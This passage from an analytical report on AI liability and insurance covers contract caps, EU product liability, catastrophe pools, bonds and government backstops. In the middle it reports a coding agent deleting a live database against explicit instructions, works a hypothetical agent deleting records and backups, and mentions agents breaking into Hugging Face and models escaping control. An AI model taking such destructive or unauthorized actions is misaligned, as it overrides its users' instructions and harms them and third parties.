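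If both companies can pay, the developer's share is $3 million, which the deployer may have to reimburse under its indemnity. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer owes the full $10 million plus 20 percent of the $5 million, or $11 million, and the indemnity is worth little or nothing. A developer that relies on indemnities therefore has a reason to check its customers' finances or require them to carry insurance, though it can hardly do this for every small company that uses its models.

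European law protects victims from such contracts more directly. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and member states have to write it into national law by then. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. As in American product liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one once the victim shows that it is likely.

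The directive also prevents companies from limiting or excluding their liability to the injured person by contract. A $100 cap would therefore not limit a European user's claim under the directive. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves.

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. It may also be hard to apply to bad advice, because it does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's top court considered a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product under the old directive. A developer could argue that a chatbot's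 answer is also just information. The user could reply that the defect is in the software that generated the answer, and that a newspaper contains no software.

### Developer or deployer in American law

American law has no general rule for dividing blame for an agent's act, but the Trump administration is relying on liability anyway. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that those laws may not be strong enough. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to any harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

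By analogy with older cases, the deployer pays for the harm an AI agent does at work if the agent is like an employee, but the manufacturer pays if it is like a machine with a faulty brake. Courts have already allowed some claims against companies other than the deployer. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software screened applications for employers, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling only let the case go ahead, and it concerned discrimination law, so it is weak evidence of how courts will treat accidents.

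Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule doesn't determine how much each company should pay.

Standard contract terms fill part of this gap. If OpenAI makes its customers responsible for their agents, a customer will find it harder to recover from OpenAI, however courts eventually divide fault. The clause doesn't make it harder for a third party harmed by the agent to recover from OpenAI.

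### An agent that deletes a customer's records

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an investor, Jason Lemkin, even though he had told it not to change anything. Lemkin restored the data, and Replit's chief executive apologized and promised a refund.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm handles payroll and taxes for 300 small businesses in the United States. It pays a developer $60,000 a year for a frontier model and has built an agent on it. The staff tell the agent to archive old files, but it deletes current records and their backups. The firm spends $400,000 restoring them and loses $1.1 million in profit as clients leave. The clients lose $3 million to tax penalties and late payments.

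The firm first seeks compensation from the developer. The firm's lost profit is an indirect loss, which the terms exclude. It has a better claim for the cost of restoring the records, but the cap limits that to $60,000. If the developer is Anthropic, the firm may get nothing, because Anthropic's terms also exclude lost data. The copyright indemnity doesn't apply, because the claim doesn't involve copyright.

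The clients then sue the firm, which owes them $3 million unless its own contracts with them cap its liability. The firm's errors and omissions policy may pay if it doesn't exclude AI-related claims.

The clients could also sue the developer, and the developer's cap wouldn't bind them because they never agreed to it. But American courts usually don't let people recover purely financial losses from a stranger who was careless. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, for example, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses couldn't sue the gas company in negligence for lost income alone. The clients would have to persuade a court that the deleted records were their property, or find some other exception.

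If one client sued the developer and won $500,000, the firm might have to pay that as well. Under OpenAI's agreement, customers cover, without a cap, claims related to the applications they build. Anthropic could try a similar argument, because its customers cover claims related to data they provide.

If no client wins against the developer, the losses fall as follows:

| Loss | Amount | Who pays |
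|---|---|---|
| Restoring the records | $400,000 | The firm, minus at most $60,000 from the developer |
| The firm's lost profit | $1.1 million | The firm |
| The clients' losses | $3 million | The firm or its insurer, and the clients for any shortfall |

The developer pays at most 1.3 percent of the $4.5 million total. If the firm has no insurance and only $2 million left, the clients bear $1 million themselves.

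Some of this is reasonable, because the firm decided to let the agent reach the backups and could have prevented most of the damage by keeping a copy the agent couldn't touch. But the developer probably knew much more about how often its model misreads such an instruction, and it loses almost nothing. The clients had no information and no say, and they could lose more than the developer does.

The result would be different if the agent had deleted the family photographs of 200,000 European households from an online storage service. These are not work data, so the households could claim against the developer under the new directive if the model was defective. A typical household might lose only €200, but the losses would total €40 million. The developer could ask the storage company to reimburse it but could not use a €60,000 cap against the families.

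## Catastrophic losses: pools, bonds and government cover

Private insurers would pay only a small part of a catastrophic loss. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell a developer several hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Cyber cover typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit. He expects no cover to be available much above $500 million unless the government intervenes. In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, $500 million would pay half a percent of the damages.

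The obstacles to covering catastrophic losses are too little capital, losses that are hard to estimate or prove, shared faults and moral hazard. Each arrangement below removes some of these obstacles and leaves others.

| Arrangement | Who pays, in order | What triggers payment | Main obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear-style layers** | The operator's insurers, then all operators, then whatever Congress decides | Claims from a nuclear accident | Capacity |
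| **Mutual owned by developers** | The developer's deductible, then the members' pooled money, then reinsurers | A covered claim against a member | Incentive, and some capacity |
| **Shared residual liability** | The responsible developer, then its rivals | Damages that the responsible developer can't pay | Incentive, and some capacity |
| **Catastrophe bond** | Investors, up to the amount they put in | A court award, a measured event or an industry-wide total | Capacity |
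| **Government indemnity with risk-based fees** | The government, which collects fees beforehand | A disaster that the program covers | Capacity and incentive |
| **Terrorism-style cover** | Insurers up to a deductible, then mostly the government | An attack that the government certifies, with losses above a threshold | Capacity and correlation |

### The nuclear precedent

American electricity companies in the 1950s did not want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this by stacking several sources of money. For large reactors, they now work as follows:

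1. The operator buys $500 million of cover for each site from a pool of private insurers.
2. If claims exceed that, the operators of all the other reactors pay too, up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this raises nearly $16 billion.
3. Above that total, the operators owe nothing more. The Act commits Congress to take whatever action it thinks necessary to compensate the public, but it sets no money aside.

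*Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the nuclear operators' shared layer at about $13 billion, which was roughly correct until an inflation adjustment in 2023. Operators pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years.

The Act also channels liability to the operator. Its cover pays for anyone legally responsible for the accident, such as the company that built the reactor, so compensation comes from the same funds whoever the victims sue. The Paris Convention, which applies mainly in Western Europe, goes further and lets victims sue only the operator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the Convention's minimum layers of cover as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries jointly.

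Critics call the American cap a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents. Estimates of its value vary widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected their calculation and got about $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office got about $600,000. The estimates depend mostly on the probability of a worst-case accident, which has never happened in the United States.

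Defenders say that the Act gave private insurers the confidence to enter the market. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that the government has made a modest profit from the fees it charged, which is a good reply to the complaint that taxpayers subsidize nuclear power. But the cap's main cost would fall on the victims of an accident whose damages exceeded it, and the government's profit does not compensate them.

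The owner of Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation since the 2011 accident, several times what the American layers would provide. Japan does not cap an operator's liability, but the company could pay only because a state-backed fund advanced the money. Other Japanese nuclear operators must also contribute to that fund.

US operators have never had to use their shared layer of cover. Insurers paid about $71 million over the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, well within the private cover available at the time. The precedent is strong evidence that layered cover can help an industry start, but there is no evidence about how well it would compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

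*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but notes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes seem less clear. Two other differences are important. Instruments can trace radiation to a particular plant, while AI harm may be harder to trace to one developer. The United States can also spread the cost of a nuclear accident across about 95 reactors, but it has only a handful of frontier AI developers.

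### Trout's plan for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear rules to Critical AI Occurrences, its term for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define these events by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what was damaged (such as a power grid).

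Only the developer would be liable for such an event, up to a cap and whether or not it had been careful. It could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the cap would probably achieve little. Developers would also have to buy insurance.

His case for the cap has several steps:

- A company's assets limit what it can pay anyway, so a cap set well above those assets, with compulsory insurance, still improves on the present situation.
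- Without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive.
- Once the possible bill is very large, raising it further would not make developers more careful. They would simply do less.
- Frontier AI may bring large benefits to people who don't pay for it, which justifies keeping premiums affordable.

The third step is the most doubtful. If a model has a real chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, doing less may be the right response, and a $200 billion cap would let the developer ignore four-fifths of the harm. Trout's argument is stronger if the chance of such a loss is tiny, because fear of it would then mostly prevent useful work.

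Trout's cap could also exceed what a developer can pay. The nuclear cap roughly equals the total in the private and shared layers, so operators can pay what they owe. A developer that owes $100 billion under Trout's cap might have $20 billion and an insurance policy for a few billion more. His rule settles who is liable, but other arrangements would have to cover the shortfall.

Exclusive liability makes insurance cheaper, because one policy covers the risk and fewer companies hire lawyers to fight over it. It could also make deployers careless, since nobody harmed by their agents in a catastrophe could sue them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that such rules typically decide only whom victims can sue. The developer could still seek reimbursement from a careless deployer, which would give deployers some incentive to be careful.

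Somebody would also have to decide which events qualify. Under the nuclear rules, operators give up most of their defenses only if the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," and it declined to do so for Three Mile Island. A regulator judging an AI accident would have even less basis for a decision, particularly for near-catastrophes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

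### A mutual owned by the developers

Developers could create some of the missing cover themselves by forming a mutual. Members pay premiums into a common fund, which pays their claims and returns any surplus to them.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argue that frontier AI companies should form a mutual. They expect it to enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. They think courts do this badly because they are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation of what went wrong. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from such a scheme. Kvist, one of its founders, used to work at Anthropic.

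Insurance mutuals have improved safety before. Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* cites a fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. In the nuclear industry, members of the mutual Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited must also belong to a self-regulating body that inspects plants. When one company ignored the body's warnings, the body passed them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

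The nuclear industry's experience is good evidence that competitors can police one another when an accident at one would hurt them all. It is weaker evidence about compensating victims, because the nuclear mutual mainly covers damage to its members' own plants, while the private insurers' pool covers claims by the public.

Trout doubts that developers would form a mutual without pressure. He would require the few most advanced developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer other than their own captives. If the developers failed to set up a mutual, the government would make insurance companies form a pool and sell the developers cover. He expects the pool to charge much more than a mutual would, which gives developers a reason to form one. He also suggests that developers lend the mutual their engineers, since insurers have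 little AI expertise.

#### Few members and shared failures

Shipowners have insured third-party claims through mutuals for more than a century, and these mutuals now cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They can pool their losses because they insure thousands of ships.

Suppose five AI developers form a mutual, and each independently has a 2 percent chance a year of a $10 billion loss. The mutual would pay an average of $1 billion a year, or $200 million per member. In about nine years out of ten it would pay nothing, and in nearly all the remaining years it would owe $10 billion at once. To have $10 billion available from the start, each member would need to contribute $2 billion, ten times its expected yearly cost.

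If five AI developers had to raise the $16 billion that the nuclear operators' shared layer would provide, each would owe $3.2 billion, or $4 billion if the company that caused the accident had gone bankrupt. The largest developers could afford that, but a five-member mutual would mostly spread each member's costs over time and would spread them much less across companies.

The losses might not be independent either. Someone could find a way around safeguards that works on every developer's models, or a security hole at a cloud company could expose several developers. A disaster at one developer could also lead governments to restrict all of them, so the pool's members would receive a large bill just as their income fell. Reinsurers could take some of this risk, but they already worry about AI losses in their other business.

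#### Antitrust law

A mutual's members would be competitors agreeing on safety rules, which could conflict with antitrust law. An agreement to secure test environments is probably easy to defend, but one to delay the next generation of models looks much more like a cartel limiting supply. US law partly exempts the business of insurance from antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption doesn't protect boycotts. If the law made cover compulsory and the mutual refused it to a newcomer, the newcomer could argue that its rivals had shut it out of the market.

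In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let AI companies coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether this would strengthen the largest companies. Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to work together on safety (Business Today, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*).

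Lehane may be right about sharing research, but a mutual that sets prices and can refuse cover would do much more than share research. Letting outside directors rather than competitors decide who gets cover would remove part of the problem.

Ordinary insurers could also help to enforce a voluntary agreement between developers. According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse directors' and officers' cover because of a safety problem that a company had reported internally under such an agreement. This would give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to prefer that problems go unreported.

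### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that AI companies be collectively liable for catastrophic damages. The company that caused the harm pays first, and if it runs out of money, its rivals pay the rest. Companies don't have to buy insurance or build up a fund. The main aim is to give rivals a reason to monitor one another.

In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion won't spend $300 million a year to cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, because it ignores the $80 billion it couldn't pay. If four rivals had to cover that $80 billion, the precaution would save them 1 percent of it, or $800 million a year between them. They could pay for the whole precaution and still be $500 million ahead.

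However, each rival saves only $200 million, so none would pay the $300 million alone. They would have to agree to split it, at $75 million each, or jointly press the developer to pay. Either way they would have to cooperate, which raises the antitrust problem again.

Developers in a pool also need to know what happens inside their competitors. In a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Friedman argues that AI develops far faster than regulators can respond, and that leading AI companies generally have more expertise and resources than regulators. Rivals would understand a test report better than most officials would. But a developer has good reason to hide its methods from rivals, who have good reason to exaggerate the dangers it poses. An independent inspector who reports to all the companies could reduce both problems.

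The rule is also harsh on careful companies. A developer that spends heavily on safety could owe $20 billion because a rival didn't, while a small, reckless one would get free backing from everyone else. Charging each company according to its risk would help, but someone would have to measure that risk, as an insurer does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* replies that developers already share liability informally, through the industry's reputation.

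Shared residual liability provides no capital of its own. If two rivals in the example are also short of money, a court can order them to pay $20 billion each, but the victims may never receive it.

### Catastrophe bonds

Capital markets hold far more money than insurers do. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes drawing on that money through catastrophe bonds, which the insurance industry already uses to cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has also proposed compulsory insurance for developers.

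The developer sets up a separate company to issue the catastrophe bond and hold investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. Investors get their money back when the bond ends unless a listed catastrophe occurs, in which case some or all of it goes to pay for the damage. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims don't depend on an insurer or a rival developer being able to pay.

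Reti and Weil estimate that such a bond would lose 2 percent of its value in an average year. They think that investors would want that 2 percent plus four to six times as much again, because the risk is so uncertain:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would pay for only a twentieth of a $100 billion disaster. At these prices, developers would pay five to seven times what they expect to get back, so most would probably buy cover through the bonds only if the law required it or if they valued the protection very highly.

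The trigger for payment could take several forms. Paying after a court awards damages would be accurate, but victims might wait years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be quick but could miss a disaster nobody thought to list. Paying when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold would avoid arguments about which company was at fault, but it would weaken each company's reason to take care. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, for example by setting the money aside when a technical failure occurs and releasing it after a court confirms who is liable.

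The bonds are also meant to make developers safer. Independent evaluators would produce a Catastrophic Risk Index, similar to a credit rating, and developers with worse scores would pay a higher coupon. This incentive grows with the size of the market. A developer responsible for a fifth of a $500 million bond would pay $4 million a year more at a 14 percent coupon than at 10 percent. For a fifth of a $5 billion market, the difference would be $40 million. Neither amount would persuade a developer to spend $300 million on a precaution, although the published score might embarrass it into doing so.

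Investors buy hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster, however, would probably push down AI shares just as holders of AI catastrophe bonds lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this risk by betting against technology shares. That protects an individual investor, but whoever takes the other side of the bet bears the loss.

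Reti and Weil argue that even a failed bond sale would be useful, because it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But a sale could also fail because investors did not know how high the risk was. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* (2026) argues that risk, in economics, means quantifiable probabilities, and that AI threats are too new and poorly understood for buyers or sellers to price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that developers know much more about the danger than investors do, so someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing it. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market.

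### Government cover and expert-set fees

Only governments can cover losses in the hundreds of billions. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, suggests copying the nuclear model, with compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance for rare disasters.

The aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks is the main argument for arranging this in advance. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the attacks caused about $150 billion of losses in today's money, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. Fear accounted for most of the rest, but insurers added to the losses by suddenly excluding terrorism. Airlines and builders then could not get the cover their lenders required, and flights and construction projects stopped.

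The usual objection to government cover is that it makes companies careless. To address this, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging developers a fee that reflects how dangerous their models are. The nuclear program did this only crudely, because its fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so a safer plant of the same size paid the same amount.

Under Trout's plan, any developer training a model above a set amount of computing would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The government would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a yearly survey of experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely it is. If a developer trains one model a year and the experts think it has a 2 percent chance of causing the $100 billion disaster, the fee would be $2 billion. If the more secure test environment lowered their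 estimate to 1 percent, the fee would fall to $1 billion, so the developer would spend the $300 million. It would do so even if it had only $20 billion, because it pays the fee before anything goes wrong.

#### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Nobody can check an expert's estimate of a disaster that has not happened, so Trout needs another way to reward honest answers. He uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The method gives high scores to answers that are more common than the experts predicted.

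Suppose the question is whether a certain model has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster within a year. The experts predict that 25 percent of them will say yes, but 40 percent do. The scores, using natural logarithms, are:

- Yes: ln(0.40 / 0.25) ≈ 0.47
- No: ln(0.60 / 0.75) ≈ −0.22

Experts who said yes therefore earn more. Everyone also earns something for predicting the others' answers accurately.

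The method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An expert who has seen worrying test results will suspect that colleagues have too, and will therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. An honest "yes" should then score best. This holds only if the expert believes that most others are honest too.

Developers have a reason to lie, because low estimates mean low fees. Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, so lying could lower only its rivals' fees. He would also require most of the experts to be independent, and he would fine developers that colluded and reward people who reported them.

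These safeguards are sensible, but the method can only reveal what experts honestly think. If they are all guessing, it will reward honest guesses, and an estimate of 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent would raise the fee from $200 million to $2 billion. The experts would also have to know enough about the test environment to lower their estimate when a developer improved it. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

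He would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favors projects with many supporters. Each project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. This rewards research that helps the whole industry, which no single developer has enough reason to pay for.

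#### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers already estimate the cost of hypothetical disasters for the US government. Under a 2002 law, insurers must offer businesses cover against terrorism. After a large attack, each insurer pays losses up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the law covers, and the government pays 80 percent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in losses would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million. For the smaller of these attacks, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on business insurance.

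*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying one part of this program, the yearly "data call," in which the Treasury describes an attack in detail and insurers have to estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud company for up to a week. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion.

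For AI, officials would write scenarios such as a model disabling a payment system. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts tend to infer future dangers only from past ones, so somebody has to imagine new disasters systematically before anyone can quantify them.

Carpenter and his co-authors admit that AI disasters could be much larger than terrorist attacks and that one could trigger another. But they argue that much of the damage would be familiar, because a power cut costs about the same whether a person or an AI system causes it. They add that people thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001, and that the whole program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. This is a convincing case for trying the exercise, because even rough estimates would help the government plan.

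A data call alone would not produce a price, because it estimates how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is. A $240 billion loss would justify a yearly charge of $2.4 billion if it happened once in 100 years, but only $24 million if it happened once in 10,000 years. Trout's survey could supply the estimate of likelihood. Officials would also have to ask about total damage, not just insured damage, because insurers that exclude AI could truthfully report small losses.

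The terrorism program is a weaker model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls it a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it created moral hazard. The government charges insurers nothing in advance and may not recover what it pays out after a very large attack.

### The American dispute over liability in 2026

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress not to give AI companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for," according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He argued that holding creators responsible for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that he also blamed OpenAI's management, not its AI, for the break-in at Hugging Face. He said AI companies could slow down whenever they wanted.

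Companies and officials had proposed several different measures. Amodei's waiver would have let rivals discuss safety without breaking antitrust law, and it would not have taken away any victim's right to sue. The waiver was also relevant to Bessent's advice to slow down, because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals.

Bessent's description fits other proposals better. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, according to FedScoop. In March, the administration had asked Congress for something like a liability shield that would protect developers from state penalties when others use their models unlawfully. Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* says states would keep their general powers to protect consumers and prevent fraud, so it was unclear how far the shield would reach.

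A federal backstop, which some industry officials want, would leave victims' claims intact and make taxpayers pay part of the largest ones.

Bessent's argument against a liability shield is strong for losses that a developer can afford. It is much weaker when a company with $20 billion causes a $100 billion loss, because the company has no financial reason to care about the other $80 billion even without a shield.

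Supporters of a backstop argue that the government already provides one without charging for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse. If taxpayers will end up paying anyway, the government should agree on terms in advance and demand something in return, such as fees, better security and disclosure. It could also share summary results from its classified tests of models, which would help insurers set prices.

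The main risk is that Congress would grant the cover without the conditions. An explicit promise could encourage investors to finance riskier projects, and developers would lobby to keep their fees low. A free backstop would be worse than the present unspoken promise, but a backstop would probably be better if it charged a realistic fee and started only after the developer, its insurers and its rivals had paid large amounts.

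Congress seems unlikely to decide soon. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reported in October that competing bills had little chance of advancing soon. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

### Losses that nobody can pay

All of these arrangements move money from people who have it to people who have suffered a loss, so they stop working when too few people have money left. The US government collects roughly $5 trillion a year, and a disaster large enough to need much of that would also shrink the economy it taxes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown. The government could borrow, but a loss many times larger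 than that would exceed what it could repay.

Bloomberg Law notes that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilizational scale, and Trout accepts that governments can't pay for such harm either. Bond prices would not measure the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim, so an investor could safely sell cover against it at almost any price.

Trout's fee could still influence developers, because they would pay it beforehand, but it could be extremely large. US regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of about $100 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that would justify a fee of about $100 billion for a single training run. Charging that much would in effect ban the model, and a government that rejected the estimate would have very little evidence for choosing a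 lower fee.

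## Which risks an AI developer should keep and which it should transfer

A risk that a developer understands well may be easy or hard to prove, and so may a risk that it understands no better than anyone else. Each of the four combinations occurs in practice:

| | Provable | Hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| **Core** | Claims over training data | Loss of control of a model |
| **Homogeneous** | Damage to a data center | Lost business after a rival's accident |

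According to Schrand and Unal's theory, the developer should keep the risks in the top row and transfer those in the bottom row. But outsiders can cheaply cover only the risks in the left column. The theory is therefore useful for a data center, but hardly anyone would agree to a transfer of the risk of losing business after a rival's accident.

Four questions help to decide what to do with a particular risk:

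1. Does the developer know more about it than outsiders do, and earn a return for bearing it?
2. Can someone prove the loss and its cause?
3. Can an insurer pool it?
4. Can the developer pay if it keeps the risk?

Answering yes to questions 1 and 4 favors keeping a risk, and answering yes to questions 2 and 3 favors transferring it. If the answer to question 4 is no, the developer can't really keep the risk, because victims bear any losses the developer fails to pay.

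The answer to question 4 can change quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Together with what it held in June, that comes to roughly $239 billion, not counting what it has earned or spent since. Anthropic has promised more than that to its computing suppliers, but it could now pay almost any damages a court has so far awarded against a technology company.

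### Data center property

A developer knows less than its insurers about fires and storms. The industrial property insurer FM studied 15 years of data center losses and found that fires caused 10.9 percent of the incidents but 42.3 percent of the cost, according to Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026). Damage from fires and storms is also easy to prove, so it looks like the clearest case for insurance. Owners buy a lot of this coverage, but they can't buy enough to cover a whole site.

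The buildings on a single large data center campus can now cost $20 billion. *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* (Snape, 2026) reports that Munich Re offers about $250 million of cover for one construction project, so $10 billion of cover takes 40 or more insurers. An analyst at the credit rating agency S&P estimated that insurance covers "only a third, maybe at best half" of a large campus, which leaves the owners with the rest of the risk (*Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*, ENR, 2026).

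The gap is less alarming than it sounds, because one fire is very unlikely to destroy every building. Insurers set their limits by the probable maximum loss, an engineer's estimate of the largest loss likely from a fire or storm. For a $10 billion project, the broker Marsh starts its calculations at $2.5 billion. The owner should buy cover up to a cautious estimate of that loss and, if it can afford to, keep the remote risk of a larger one.

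Storms make the estimate less reliable. Swiss Re calculates that about 40 percent of US data center capacity may be in areas with frequent tornadoes, and a tornado can hit several buildings on a campus at once. According to ENR, Swiss Re estimates that a natural catastrophe could cause a loss of close to $10 billion at one site. A company the size of Google could pay that, but a smaller company that borrowed to build the site might not survive it.

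Lost income is a larger problem. ENR reports that the rent an owner loses when a storm delays a campus can almost equal the cost of construction, and that insurers offer much lower limits when a policy covers that rent. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* explains that downtime losses are complicated for the largest cloud companies because the losses depend on computing capacity and on links with other data centers. Even the damage from a fire is therefore only partly provable. S&P expects these companies to keep covering much of the risk through captives.

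Anthropic rents computing from cloud companies, so a fire at a data center would damage the cloud company's property but could leave Anthropic unable to serve its customers. Anthropic has warned investors that its business interruption insurance may not fully cover losses from war, terrorism or natural disasters, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. A developer that rents computing should therefore negotiate for replacement capacity and for the right to stop paying when the supplier can't provide it.

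Insurers will cover much larger losses for buildings than for liability. Aon (2026) offers data center owners up to $5 billion for construction and property losses, but only $400 million for cyberattacks and technology errors, and $100 million for injuries and damage to third parties in the United States. Some of the difference reflects lower demand for liability coverage, since data centers rarely injure outsiders. But the limits also fall as losses get harder to estimate.

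### Interest rates and currencies

A developer that sells subscriptions in euros and pays for computing in dollars loses money when the euro falls against the dollar. It should lock in an exchange rate with a bank, because doing so costs little and the developer has no special insight into currencies.

A developer with floating-rate debt should hedge its interest-rate risk only on the difference between its cash and that debt, because a fall in rates reduces both the interest it earns and the interest it pays. A fall of one percentage point would cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion a year on the $131.7 billion it held in June, before counting any savings on floating-rate debt.

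For the richest developers, hedging these risks is cheap but not very important. Froot and colleagues argue that firms should hedge because a shortage of cash forces them to cancel good investments, and losing $1.3 billion would hardly force Anthropic to cancel a model. Hedging matters much more for a developer that depends on borrowed money.

### Lost business after a rival's accident

If one developer causes a disaster, customers and governments may turn against all developers. No developer understands this risk much better than the others or earns anything for bearing it, so in theory they should all transfer it.

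Anthropic's results show why it is difficult to insure a developer against its rivals' accidents. Its revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considers slow by its standards. He mentions a strong new OpenAI model, concerns about how Anthropic keeps customers' data, some unpopular releases and possibly the time of year. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face that quarter. Nobody could say how much of Anthropic's slowdown the break-in caused, or whether it instead sent customers to Anthropic.

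A contract could avoid this problem by paying a fixed sum for each day that a government order keeps a developer's models off the market. But every developer might claim at once, so the seller would have to be someone other than an AI company and would probably charge a lot. For now, a developer should keep this risk and prepare for it by holding cash and asking suppliers to accept lower payments during a ban. Cloud companies may refuse, since a ban would hurt them too.

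### Routine output errors

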